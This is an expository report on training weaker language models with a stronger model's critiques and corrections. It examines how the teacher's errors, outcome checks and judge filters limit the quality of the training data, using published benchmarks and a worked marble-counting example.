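# Training a weaker model on a stronger model's critiques and corrections: how the teacher's accuracy limits the gain

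## How a stronger model's feedback is turned into training data

In training on critiques and corrections, a language model (the student) learns from written feedback by another model (the teacher), which is usually stronger. The teacher reads the student's answers and writes critiques explaining what is wrong with them, and often corrections, which are better versions of the answers. Developers then train the student on these texts. Research groups have used the method for mathematics, general conversation and safety training, partly because it costs less than paying people to write the same feedback. But the teacher's mistakes also end up in the training data, so people often claim that the teacher's accuracy caps what the student can gain. This report calls that claim the quality bound.

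### Fine-tuning, distillation and preference training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Supervised fine-tuning starts with a model that already has general training and adjusts its parameters to make target texts more probable given their paired inputs. It does this by minimising −log P(target | input). This formula doesn't depend on whether the target is correct, so training makes wrong targets more probable in the same way as right ones.

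In distillation, another model supplies the training signal. In the simplest form, the teacher solves a set of problems and the student learns to reproduce the solutions. Preference training instead uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on these pairs to favor the better answer. An older method first trains a separate model to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning to train the student to produce answers that score highly.

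### From a wrong answer to a training item

An, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, had GPT-4 correct the mistakes of various models. In one of their training items, the student model has to work out how many marbles Courtney has in three jars. The first jar holds 80, the second twice as many, and the third a quarter as many as the first. The student correctly calculates 160 for the second jar and 20 for the third, but in Step 3 it adds only those two numbers and gets 180. The correct total, including the first jar, is 260.

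**The student answers.** An and colleagues sampled several solutions per question from a pool of models that included GPT-4, and kept only those with a wrong final answer. Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, sample from the model they are about to train, so that the feedback addresses errors this student makes.

**The teacher critiques.** GPT-4 received the question, the wrong solution and four worked examples of good feedback. In the marbles problem, it identified Step 3 as the error and explained that the sum covers only the second and third jars. In *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve by Learning from Language Feedback*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a different prompt, which asked GPT-4 Turbo for weaknesses, advice, a score from 1 to 10 and an improved answer.

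**The teacher usually writes the correction**, using the question, the student's attempt and its own critique. In the marble example, the correction keeps Steps 1 and 2 and restarts at Step 3: 80 + 160 + 20 = 260. Some newer methods have the student do the rewriting. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student rewrites the end of its own solution after reading the feedback, and the teacher only scores the rewrite.

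**Some methods filter out bad corrections before training.** An and colleagues used problems with known correct answers, called reference answers, and kept a correction only if its final answer matched. For the marble problem, they kept only corrections that ended in 260. Open-ended requests have no reference answer, so this kind of outcome check doesn't work for them. Hu and colleagues instead dropped items where the teacher scored the correction lower than the original. They had the teacher score the two versions separately because it sometimes gave a correction a higher score merely for having its own earlier feedback in view. The published algorithm of Kapusuzoglu and colleagues has no filter and adds every item to the training set.

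**The student trains.** In the marble item, the input is the question plus the wrong solution, and the target is the feedback and the corrected steps. Only the target counts towards the loss. An and colleagues found that training on a mix of such items and ordinary worked solutions gave better results than training on worked solutions alone. At test time, the student gets only the question and answers it directly.

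### Wrong critiques of the same answer

The teacher might have misjudged the marbles problem by approving every step and the wrong answer of 180. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, call this rubber-stamping. They saw it often when a 72-billion-parameter model judged solutions without a correct one to compare them with. An outcome check would remove this example because the correct answer is 260.

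The teacher might instead misread the problem and write, "Step 2 is wrong. The third jar holds a quarter of the *second* jar, so 40 marbles, and the total is 80 + 160 + 40 = 280." This critique adds the missing jar to the total but replaces a correct step with a wrong one. It is worded as confidently as the correct critique. The outcome check removes it too.

A third invented critique reads, "Step 2 is wrong, because the third jar is not full yet," and is followed by 80 + 160 + 20 = 260. The diagnosis is nonsense, but the item passes because the final number matches. An and colleagues print a real example, GPT-4's correction of a solution to a problem about three people's car photos. GPT-4 blamed a correct subtraction in Step 1, but the error was in Step 2, which credited Tim's photos to Tom. The correction still reached the right answer, 38.

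### What the student learns to write

The same feedback can feed quite different training tasks. The table sets three of them beside ordinary distillation.

| Training target | What the student is given | What it learns to write | In the marble case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own solution (ordinary distillation) | Question | A solution the teacher wrote from scratch | The teacher's own route to 260 |
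| Copy the correction | Question | The corrected answer | The student's Steps 1 and 2, then the repaired sum |
| Copy the critique | Question and wrong answer | The critique | "Step 3 leaves out the first jar" |
| Correct when shown the critique | Question, wrong answer and critique | The corrected answer | The repaired solution, with the diagnosis in view |

Training the student to copy the correction is the closest method to ordinary distillation. In both, the student learns to produce a good answer from the question, without seeing its own failed attempt during training. But a correction can keep the sound parts of that attempt and change the rest, while a teacher's own solution doesn't depend on what the student wrote. The correction is therefore presumably easier to imitate, since much of it is already in the student's style.

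*Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) trains the student to produce the critique, maximising P(critique | question, answer). None of the training items require the student to solve a problem from scratch, but practice at critiquing still improved its problem solving in the paper's mathematics tests. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) similarly trains the student to predict the teacher's feedback, and at test time the student criticises and revises its own answers.

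Kapusuzoglu and colleagues put the critique in the input instead of the output, so the student learns P(correction | question, wrong answer, critique). At test time, the student gets the question without a wrong answer or critique. The method therefore relies on practice at correcting diagnosed errors to change how the student answers a question the first time, and their benchmark gains suggest that it can.

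A student trained to write critiques is trained to reproduce the teacher's false diagnoses. Using the critique only as input avoids this, but the correction may still contain the same mistake because the teacher wrote it after writing the critique. For example, a teacher whose critique mistakenly puts 40 marbles in the third jar will probably carry the error into its correction and write 280 there.

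In practice the targets are combined, as in the marble item, where the model is trained to produce both the explanation and the corrected steps. Hu and colleagues train on the whole sequence of answer, critique and correction, and later use pairs of original and corrected answers for preference training. In the marble case, that would mean training the model to prefer the 260 solution to the 180 one.

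### Where the method came from

The first feedback of this kind came from people. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) wrote comments on 100 machine-made summaries of Reddit posts. A model from the GPT-3 family produced 20 revisions of each summary. The researchers used an automatic measure to pick the revision most similar to the comment, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the picks. This method was later called imitation learning from language feedback. Human judges preferred the resulting summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time, compared with 44% after fine-tuning on the unrevised summaries. That margin is thin, given 100 test posts and error bars of five points. The method also depended on a large model. In a side test where models had to delete specified words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter versions succeeded a little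 over a third of the time and the smaller ones less than a tenth.

The follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), gave less support to the small-sample result. With 100 revisions, feedback from many annotators and better human summaries for comparison, fine-tuning scored 19.6% whether the summaries were revised or not. Human feedback was also expensive. Hu and colleagues put the cost of that project at $40,000 for about 60,000 pieces of feedback.

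*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports training a model to write critiques. People rated its critiques as helpful more often than those of baseline models without this training, but much less often than critiques written by humans. Larger models could also use critiques to improve answers.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, then took people out of the feedback step for harmful content. A model answered a provocative request, then criticised and revised its answer four times, each time using one of 16 written principles. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh model on the revisions, an early case of copying the correction. In a further phase, a model picked the less harmful of two answers, and those choices became preference data.

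In that work, the 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. For large models, skipping the critique made almost no difference. An inaccurate critique therefore does not always limit the quality of the correction that follows. It is less clear how far this extends beyond harmlessness, because a harmful answer has many acceptable rewrites, while the marble problem has only one correct total.

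*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) prompted a single model to answer, comment on its answer and revise it in a loop, without any training. This improved results by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. In other work, such as the marble paper, a strong model corrected weaker ones and the corrections were used for fine-tuning.

### Three readings of the quality bound

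Tang and colleagues write that when people or stronger models supply the feedback for training a critic, the quality of its critiques is "inherently bounded by the capabilities of the supervisors". Bai and colleagues had earlier written that AI supervision can keep working as models improve if the supervisor's ability grows in proportion. Neither statement makes clear exactly what the bound applies to, and there are at least three possibilities.

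*A cap on the accuracy of the data.* On this reading, a teacher that is right 60% of the time yields training data that is 60% right. That holds without a filter. With one, let p be the share of sound corrections and q the share of unsound ones that slip through, and assume that every sound one passes. The accuracy of what remains is then

p / (p + q(1 − p)).

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, the data is about 94% accurate. It is much more accurate than the teacher because the reference answers add information that the teacher lacked.

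*Filtering limits which problems the data covers.* It removes corrections without replacing them. In the example just given, it removes 36 of every 100 items, and those are probably not a random sample. Tang and colleagues started from 665,000 pairs of problems and solutions, and about half passed their checks. The pass rate was 91.8% for a set of grade-school problems and 27.1% for olympiad problems, even though the model had a correct solution to consult while it wrote each critique. A stronger teacher loses fewer items. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), a study of students that learn from teachers' worked solutions, identifies the larger supply of usable training data as a major benefit of stronger teachers.

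The boldest reading is that the teacher's accuracy caps the student's final ability, which does not follow from the other two readings. A student might generalise from easier problems to ones the teacher never solved, or it might fail to learn from flawless data. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) studied small students whose teacher scored their own attempts, and found two limits. One was the teacher's ability, and smaller students stayed further below it. The other was the student's own ability before training. After training, its success rate on a single attempt never reached the rate it could already achieve before training when given many attempts. For such a student, a more accurate teacher may not help much. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) similarly found that, in conversations where a student tries again after each comment, the gains varied much more from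 student to student than from teacher to teacher.

The teacher can also be the weaker model. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model comments on a strong model's answers, and the strong model then learns to produce, without the comments, what it would have written with them. The critic's comments have to be useful and not misleading, but it doesn't have to be able to solve the problem itself. For example, a critic that could not work out the number of marbles might still notice that the final sum leaves out the 80 from the first jar, and the student can do the addition. If the bound applies here, it depends on how well the critic spots faults, which can differ a good deal from how well it solves problems.

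## Where the teacher's critiques and corrections go wrong

To correct a wrong answer, a teacher has to find the first error, explain it, and rewrite the solution from that point so that it reaches the correct answer. The first error matters because later steps usually build on it. If the marble solution had gone on to divide its 180 marbles among four children, its answer of 45 would be wrong even though the division was right, and a teacher that blamed the division would leave the real mistake in place. A teacher can succeed at one of the three tasks and fail at the next, and an outcome check catches only some of these failures.

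### Missed errors and false alarms

A teacher can miss an error by approving a wrong answer, or raise a false alarm by faulting a correct one. Small models' mistakes are mostly missed errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), these made up 60–65% of the mistakes of the three best small judges. Their false alarms were often in competition mathematics, where they rejected correct solutions that used unusual notation or derivations.

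Larger models can accept many wrong answers and reject many correct ones. When GPT-5.5 checked advanced mathematical proofs for *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), it accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones, the latter nearly always because it was too strict. Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones. A teacher with a low rate of false alarms may therefore just be lenient.

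In some false alarms, the critic makes up the flaw it reports. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that critics almost never made up objections to correct answers on the ARC reasoning benchmark, but did so repeatedly on programming problems. Typically the critic traced the code by hand, made a mistake, and based its objection on that mistake.

If the teacher also rewrites the answer, it can mistake a right answer for a wrong one and introduce an error. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model revised another model's answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. It fixed one wrong answer and made two right answers wrong, so the number of correct answers fell from seven to six. After training on critiques by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, it fixed six and made one wrong. These counts are tiny,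 but they show why the share of wrong answers fixed means little without the share of right answers made wrong.

An and colleagues avoided this kind of damage by sending GPT-4 only solutions with a wrong final answer, but GPT-4 could still identify the wrong step as the error.

### The wrong step or the wrong reason

Strong models often disagree about where an error lies. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini quote the faulty passage in other models' solutions. In the 574 cases where all three gave a valid quote, they agreed on the location to within 10% of the solution's length only 58.2% of the time. They agreed more when the solutions came in numbered steps, so part of the disagreement is probably about where a faulty passage begins.

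A more recent pipeline did better on easier material. Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, used DeepSeek-V3.2 to correct solutions to school and competition mathematics problems by student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They checked 50 of the corrections by hand and found that the teacher had located the first error correctly in 44, too early in four and too late in two. Locating it too early discards sound steps, but locating it too late seems worse because the teacher then presents a faulty step as correct.

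The teacher can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, as GPT-4 did with the car photos. An and colleagues graded 50 GPT-4 corrections of mistakes by LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from Meta, on grade-school problems:

- 35 were excellent: GPT-4 found the faulty step, explained it reasonably, and continued smoothly from the student's earlier steps.
- 11 were good: the diagnosis was right, but the new steps didn't quite follow from the old ones.
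- Four were poor: GPT-4 blamed the wrong step or gave an unreasonable explanation.

The grading covered only corrections that had passed the outcome check, so all 50 ended in the right number. The 8% rated poor is therefore the rate of bad diagnoses among corrections that passed, not among all the corrections GPT-4 wrote. With only 50 items, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. When the researchers tried GPT-3.5 as the corrector, nearly half of 20 corrections were poor, and they went back to GPT-4 despite the higher price. They didn't train a student on the GPT-3.5 corrections, so we can't tell how much worse it would have done.

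A critique can also identify an error correctly but give bad advice for fixing it. In an example from *Critique-RL* (2025), a partly trained critic detected the error, but its suggestion was so poor that the revised answer was wrong too, a failure that an outcome check would catch.

### Corrections that start over

One of the 11 "good" corrections is for a problem about Johnny, who walks dogs four hours a day, five days a week. In Step 1, the student calculates that he walks 20 hours a week. GPT-4 rightly faulted Step 2, and its replacement reaches the correct answer, $1,500, but it starts from 240 minutes a day and doesn't use the 20 hours. This item gives the student a good solution to train on, but doesn't show how to reach it from the student's own first step.

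Zhu and colleagues tried to prevent this with a prompt that requires the teacher to copy, word for word, the student's longest correct opening and then continue in the student's vocabulary and tone.

A failed solution may contain few correct steps for a correction to reuse. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined the failures of a model that was right 27.8% of the time. Only 32.9% of its failed solutions contained a false equation that could be located, and in 51.6% of those it was in the first step. So only about 16% of the failed solutions, 0.329 × (1 − 0.516), had correct steps before the first false equation. The paper concludes that for the other 84%, a repair is a new attempt at the whole problem.

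This probably understates how much a good teacher can keep. Every equation in the marble solution is true, including 160 + 20 = 180, but the solution is wrong because that sum leaves out a jar. By the paper's count, this solution would have nothing to preserve, yet GPT-4 kept its first two steps. Still, if a weak student goes wrong at the start, the teacher has to solve the problem itself.

### What students gained from GPT-4's corrections

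*Learning From Mistakes* remains one of the most thorough tests of such data, although its models are now old. An and colleagues collected wrong solutions from LLaMA-2, WizardLM, WizardMath, two GPT-3.5 models and GPT-4 itself. The outcome check left 12,523 corrections for GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 6,306 for MATH (competition problems) and 7,241 for a set of commonsense questions.

They also assembled ordinary worked solutions, 32,421 for GSM8K and 20,009 for MATH, from the benchmarks' training sets and from GPT-4. They again kept only the GPT-4 solutions with the right final answer. The baseline was therefore already trained partly on GPT-4's solutions, and the experiment measured what corrections add to that. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

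| Student | GSM8K, worked solutions only | GSM8K, with corrections | MATH, worked solutions only | MATH, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | 81.4 | 83.5 | 23.6 | 25.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | 76.2 | 77.9 | 19.7 | 20.8 |
| CodeLLaMA-34B | 68.8 | 71.7 | 19.1 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 62.9 | 65.7 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 52.6 | 54.1 | 8.7 | 9.4 |

The gains are small, but corrections helped in all 25 combinations of five students and five tasks. On two of those tasks, arithmetic benchmarks for which the students had no training data of their own, they gained 0.3 to 4.6 points. Corrections also improved models that others had already trained heavily on mathematics. On GSM8K, WizardMath-70B rose from 81.6% to 84.2% and MetaMath-70B from 82.3% to 85.4%.

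The researchers saved 20 versions of each student during training and reported the most accurate, which inflates the scores on both sides of the comparison. Averaging the best three versions instead left the gap for LLaMA-2-70B on GSM8K unchanged at 2.1 points.

Corrections still helped four of the five students when the training sets were the same size. The exception was LLaMA-2-7B, the smallest. The students with corrections had originally trained on more data, about 45,000 GSM8K items against 32,000, which might have explained their gains, so the researchers equalized the sets in two ways. They first cut the set with corrections to 32,000 items by removing 13,000 worked solutions at random. Then they enlarged the other set to 45,000 by adding only the corrected solution from each correction.

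The second test is more telling because both students train on the same problems and corrected solutions, but only one also trains on the wrong attempts and explanations. Corrections are slightly longer than plain solutions, so the researchers also matched the amount of text, at 5.8 million training tokens. LLaMA-2-70B then scored 83.5% with corrections and 82.1% without. Adding another million tokens of worked solutions raised the score without corrections only to 82.2%. The 1.4-point gap in the matched comparison is about 18 of the 1,319 test problems, so I read this as decent evidence that students learn something extra from corrections, but weak evidence about how much.

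They then removed parts of the corrections to see which mattered. Accuracy dropped significantly when they removed either the explanation or the corrected solution. Removing the label that identifies the faulty step did less harm, presumably because the explanation usually makes the step obvious.

### Why GPT-4 rarely fixed its own mistakes

On the MATH training problems, GPT-4 repaired 37.5% of LLaMA-2-70B's wrong solutions and 26.9% of GPT-3.5's. It repaired 217 of its own 2,696 wrong solutions, or 8.0%. The lower rate does not by itself show that models are bad at finding their own mistakes.

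But these were different problems. LLaMA-2-70B got most MATH problems wrong, including many that GPT-4 found easy. GPT-4's own mistakes are mainly on problems it finds hard. Suppose GPT-4 solves half of all problems 80% of the time and the other half never, and that it repairs an answer by simply trying the problem again. If a weak student fails every problem, GPT-4 repairs 40% of its answers. Out of 100 problems, GPT-4 itself fails 10 from the easier half and all 50 from the harder half. On a second try it solves 8 of those 60, or 13%. This gap is nearly as wide as the real one, even though nothing in the example makes GPT-4 worse at seeing its own mistakes.

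An and colleagues mention difficulty as a possible reason. Confirming this would require comparing how well GPT-4 corrects its own wrong answers and another model's on the same problems.

The 37.5% is also close to GPT-4's success rate when solving such problems from scratch. Of the 30,000 GPT-4 solutions to MATH training problems that the researchers sampled, 12,509 (42%) survived the filter. Seeing a weak model's failed attempt apparently didn't help GPT-4 much, so its ability to correct answers to hard problems seems to have depended mostly on its ability to solve them.

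### Problems the teacher cannot solve

If the teacher never reaches the right answer to a problem, the outcome check removes that problem from the training data. An and colleagues' results on MATH, which sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty, show this effect. The number of wrong solutions they collected rose from Level 1 to Level 5, but the share that GPT-4 could correct fell sharply, so the number of usable corrections rose at first and then declined.

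They responded by drawing 10,000 questions, with repeats, from those that already had a successful correction and asking GPT-4 to write a variation on each. These questions were moderately hard, because questions the student models could already solve had produced few mistakes to correct, and questions beyond GPT-4 had produced no usable corrections. Questions with many corrections were more likely to be drawn. This worked better than choosing starting questions at random. With the extra data, LLaMA-2-70B reached 29.3% on MATH, up from 25.0%. Most of the benefit required updating all of the model's parameters, since training only a small set of added parameters, which takes less compute, improved results only slightly as the data grew.

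The new questions had no reference answers, so GPT-4 supplied those too. It answered each question three times, and the majority answer became the reference. Questions with three different answers were dropped. Majority voting removes many random errors, but if GPT-4 misreads a question the same way each time, its wrong answer becomes the reference and corrections that match it pass the outcome check. The method also adds only problems that GPT-4 can handle, so it makes better use of the teacher's coverage but doesn't extend it to the hardest problems.

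Showing the teacher the reference answer yields usable corrections for more problems. Zhu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 the correct answer along with the student's attempt, and asked for five different corrections. Of the 63,062 problems that one student had got wrong at least once, 62,740 (99.5%) ended up with a usable correction. The problems were variations on GSM8K and MATH, which are not very hard for a teacher this strong, so the high coverage isn't due only to the reference answer. Showing the answer also weakens the outcome check, because a teacher that knows the result is 260 can end on 260 even if its steps don't lead there. Zhu and colleagues still describe the quality and diversity of their data as limited by the teacher's competence.

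### How well current models locate errors

Recent figures vary greatly by task. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six large models on records of AI agent runs. The models had to identify the step that human annotators had marked as the first mistake in each failed run.

| Kind of work | Average steps per run | Exact step found, worst to best model | Within three steps, best model |
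|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 28 | 7–27% | 49% |
| Computer use in a terminal | 33 | 23–32% | 54% |
| Biological data analysis | 10 | 37–63% | 84% |

The biology figures are based on only 38 failed runs. Run length seems to explain much of the difference, because the models also did worst on the longest runs within each domain. Part of the difficulty is that about 43% of failed runs had no single decisive mistake to find.

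The models were also unreliable at judging whether a run contained a mistake. On software engineering, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the faulty runs, but its precision of 61% implies that it also flagged more than half of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the faulty runs. Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on human-labelled runs, and it located mistakes better than the large models did, which suggests that a model with more general ability isn't necessarily better at finding errors.

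A newer model seems much more accurate on written reasoning. *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6 Astra to find errors in failed answers by two other models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and repair them with minimal changes. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science, and from the harder Humanity's Last Exam. A second OpenAI model reviewed 48 cases and confirmed about 90% of the errors and about 85% of the repairs, after weighting for how the sample was drawn.

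These figures and the agent results measure different things. One measures how often a model picked the same step as human annotators, and the other measures only how often a model accepted a proposed error as real. If the two OpenAI models make the same mistake, the review won't reveal it.

### Repairs on harder problems

A sound repair of one step may not be enough for the model to reach the right answer. Li and colleagues studied errors that the model tended to repeat when asked about that step alone. They inserted GPT-6 Astra's repairs into the failed solutions and let the original model continue. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3.8-27B then reached the right answer in 17 of 41 cases, compared with 7 when it tried again from the same point without the repair. On Humanity's Last Exam, it reached the right answer in 16 of 272 cases with the repair and 14 without it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash showed the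 same pattern, though with fewer cases.

Even a correct repair often fails to produce a correct solution, because the student goes on to make other mistakes. In a search puzzle where a program could supply a correct repair every time, fixing the first error raised success only from 16.5% to 45.4%. Worse repairs may therefore not fully explain the results on the harder exam. To get a complete correct solution to a hard problem, the teacher usually has to write the rest itself, so the outcome again depends on whether it can solve the problem.

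The pattern is similar in programming. *CodeWalk* (2026) placed several bugs in one file and found that every model tested repaired fewer tasks as the number of bugs grew. The stronger models could often fix each bug on its own, but an edit for one would disturb the code around another. In *From Finding to Fixing* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna repaired about 77–80% of real software faults when a separate tool had located them correctly, and 48–71% when the tool had missed them. Difficulty confounds this comparison too, since a fault that is hard to find is probably also hard to fix.

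### Work without a single right answer

Outcome checks don't work for essays, advice or open-ended research, so a revision that makes an answer worse can go straight into the training data. *CriticGen* (2026) measured how often revision makes answers worse by scoring them against rubrics before and after. Mistral-7B improved 57% of answers and made 27% worse. Qwen2.5-32B made about 4% worse. A 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically for critique and revision improved 73% and made 7% worse. All of these models are fairly small, and the rubric scores are judgements that could be wrong.

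Whether a critique helps also depends on the quality of the original answer. *HeurekaBench* (2026) added a critic to an AI agent doing open-ended scientific analysis. With Qwen3-235B, a critic that commented at the end improved weak answers but made stronger ones worse. A teacher that always suggests changes may therefore start to do more harm than good as its students improve.

When models write essays or legal answers, finding the fault may be harder than fixing it. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law and the humanities, and scored the answers with checklists. Without feedback, GPT-5 reached 29.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.3%, and most models barely improved over five rounds of revising their own answers. When told which checklist items they had missed, large models came close to full marks, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%.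 The checklists drew on reference answers, so this feedback was better informed than most teachers' would be, and some items may have given away part of the solution. Even so, an accurate list of omissions was enough for models to produce a good essay or legal answer, whereas on the hardest exam questions even a corrected step was rarely enough.

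## How the teacher's accuracy is checked

A set of corrections can run to tens of thousands of items, so developers mostly rely on automatic filters and read only a small sample themselves. The earlier formula for filtered data assumed that every sound correction passes, but a filter can also reject sound ones. Let p again be the share of the teacher's corrections that are sound, s the share of sound ones that the filter passes, and f the share of unsound ones that it passes (q in the earlier formula). The sound share of the filtered data is then

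ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

On MATH, GPT-4 repaired 37.5% of LLaMA-2-70B's wrong solutions and 8.0% of its own wrong solutions. These rates can serve as example values of p, the share of corrections that are sound before filtering. Suppose the filter passes every sound correction and one in ten unsound ones. With p = 0.375, the filtered data is 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.0625), or about 86% sound. With p = 0.08, it is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.092), or about 47% sound. The filter's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second there are more than 11 unsound corrections for every sound one, so the tenth that pass still outnumber the sound ones.

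The table gives the sound share of the filtered data for a filter that passes every sound correction.

| Sound before filtering | 2% of unsound ones pass | 10% pass | 30% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 99% | 97% | 91% |
| 37.5% | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| 8% | 81% | 47% | 22% |

A filter multiplies the odds that a correction is sound by s/f, which is 10 in the worked example. A filter that rejects half of the sound corrections can therefore still work well if it passes only 1% of the unsound ones, because it multiplies the odds by 50. In the 8% case, this raises the share of kept corrections that are sound to 81%, but the filter keeps only about 5% of all corrections.

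### Right answers with faulty steps

For mathematics, the usual filter is the outcome check, which misses any mistake that leaves the final answer intact.

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how often solutions with the right final answer contained a faulty step. They collected solutions by 12 open models and asked people with doctoral-level training in mathematics to find the first error in each. The share of right-answer solutions with a faulty step was 3.5% on GSM8K and 18.8% on MATH. On two sets with olympiad-level problems, it was 32.2% (OlympiadBench) and 51.8% (Omni-MATH). A check of the final answer alone would have passed all of these flawed solutions.

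These were ordinary attempts by fairly small models, and a strong teacher's corrections may contain fewer errors. The annotators also counted missing conditions and justifications as errors, and some of those omissions probably do little harm to a student model.

The check does worse on harder problems for two likely reasons. Sound solutions are rarer, which lowers p. The share of unsound solutions that pass, f, may also rise, because longer solutions leave more room for a mistake that cancels out or doesn't affect the result. If only p mattered, weak models should have had more faulty steps behind their right answers than strong models on the same problems. Zheng and colleagues found no model that stood out, which hints that f rises too, but this is weak evidence because each model supplied only about 60 right answers per olympiad set.

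The outcome check seems to reject few sound solutions. In fewer than 1% of cases, the annotators found no error in a solution whose final answer didn't match the reference. Most of those were olympiad problems.

A matching answer is weaker evidence that the critique is right than that the correction is right, because a teacher can reach 260 marbles even when its diagnosis of the error makes no sense. This may not matter much if the student trains only on the correction, but if the student is meant to learn to write critiques, the developer needs to check the diagnosis itself.

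### Finding the first wrong step

One way to test a critic's diagnoses is to compare them with human labels. ProcessBench has 3,400 labelled solutions, and for each one the critic must identify the first wrong step or state that there is none. Zheng and colleagues report accuracy separately for faulty and sound solutions, then combine the two accuracies into an F1 score by taking their harmonic mean. The score is low if either accuracy is low, so a critic that approves everything scores zero. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

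| Critic | GSM8K, first error found | GSM8K, sound solutions approved | Omni-MATH, first error found | Omni-MATH, sound solutions approved | Average F1, all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 42.5 | 7.8 | 26.1 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.7 | 100.0 | 0.9 | 98.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.8 | 96.9 | 36.6 | 90.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 91.2 | 45.2 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6 | 95.3 | 55.7 | 68.0 | 71.5 |
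| o1-mini | 88.9 | 97.9 | 74.8 | 91.7 | 87.9 |

The two smallest models both did poorly, Llama-3-8B because it flagged nearly everything as wrong and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B because it flagged almost nothing. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B have nearly the same F1, but on Omni-MATH GPT-4o found more errors and raised far more false alarms than Qwen2.5-72B.

Whether GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-72B would make the better teacher depends on how often the student is right. If 800 of 1,000 olympiad-level solutions are sound, then at the rates in the table, GPT-4o would locate about 90 of the 200 errors and raise about 275 false alarms. Qwen2.5-72B would locate about 73 errors and raise about 73 false alarms. GPT-4o would therefore find about 17 more errors but raise about 200 more false alarms, each of which could lead to a "correction" of a sound solution. If an outcome check has already removed the solutions with right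 answers, false alarms matter much less and GPT-4o becomes the better choice.

The trade-off isn't fixed, since o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, did better than GPT-4o on both counts. All of these models date from 2024, and current ones would almost certainly score higher. But GPT-5.5 still made many mistakes of both kinds in 2026 on the harder material in AdvancedMathBench.

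Zheng and colleagues also tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Developers often train these without human labels, by estimating how often a model that continues from a step reaches the right final answer. Math-Shepherd, which was trained this way, had an average F1 of 31.5%, while a model the researchers trained on human step labels reached 56.5%. The two models differ in other ways, but the result fits the figures on faulty steps. If a model often reaches the right answer despite a mistake, labels based on final answers will mark some mistakes as correct.

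A critic can also identify the incorrect step but misdiagnose the error. Tang and colleagues found several such cases when they used ProcessBench. In one, the critic agreed with the human annotators that Step 2 was incorrect, but it got the graph theory behind the problem wrong and corrected the answer to 22 handshakes instead of 12. Tang and colleagues therefore gave credit only if the critic identified the incorrect step and wrote a correction that led to a valid solution.

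Requiring the teacher to name the right step and then solve the problem correctly removes many lucky guesses, but it would still let through critiques that name the right step for a bad reason.

### Judgements by other models

Where there is no reference answer, developers often ask a judge model to score the original answer and the correction. They can use the scores to catch a correction that is plainly worse than the original, but may miss other errors if the judge makes the same mistakes as the teacher.

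In the earlier example of a teacher whose corrections are 60% sound, a filter that passed 10% of the unsound ones left data that was about 94% sound. Suppose instead that the filter is a judge that shares half of the teacher's misconceptions, and that it passes every correction based on one of them and 10% of the other unsound corrections. It then passes 55% of the unsound corrections overall, and the filtered data is only 73% sound. In the marble problem, a judge that also reads "a quarter as many as the first" as a quarter of the second jar would approve the correction to 280.

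A judge from the teacher's own model family may well share the teacher's errors, because the two models probably learned from much of the same data. The size of this effect has to be measured, and the 55% is only an illustration. The same arithmetic applies to stacking filters. If two filters each multiply the odds by 10 and their mistakes are independent, together they multiply the odds by 100. If the second filter passes every error that the first one missed, adding it does not improve the odds.

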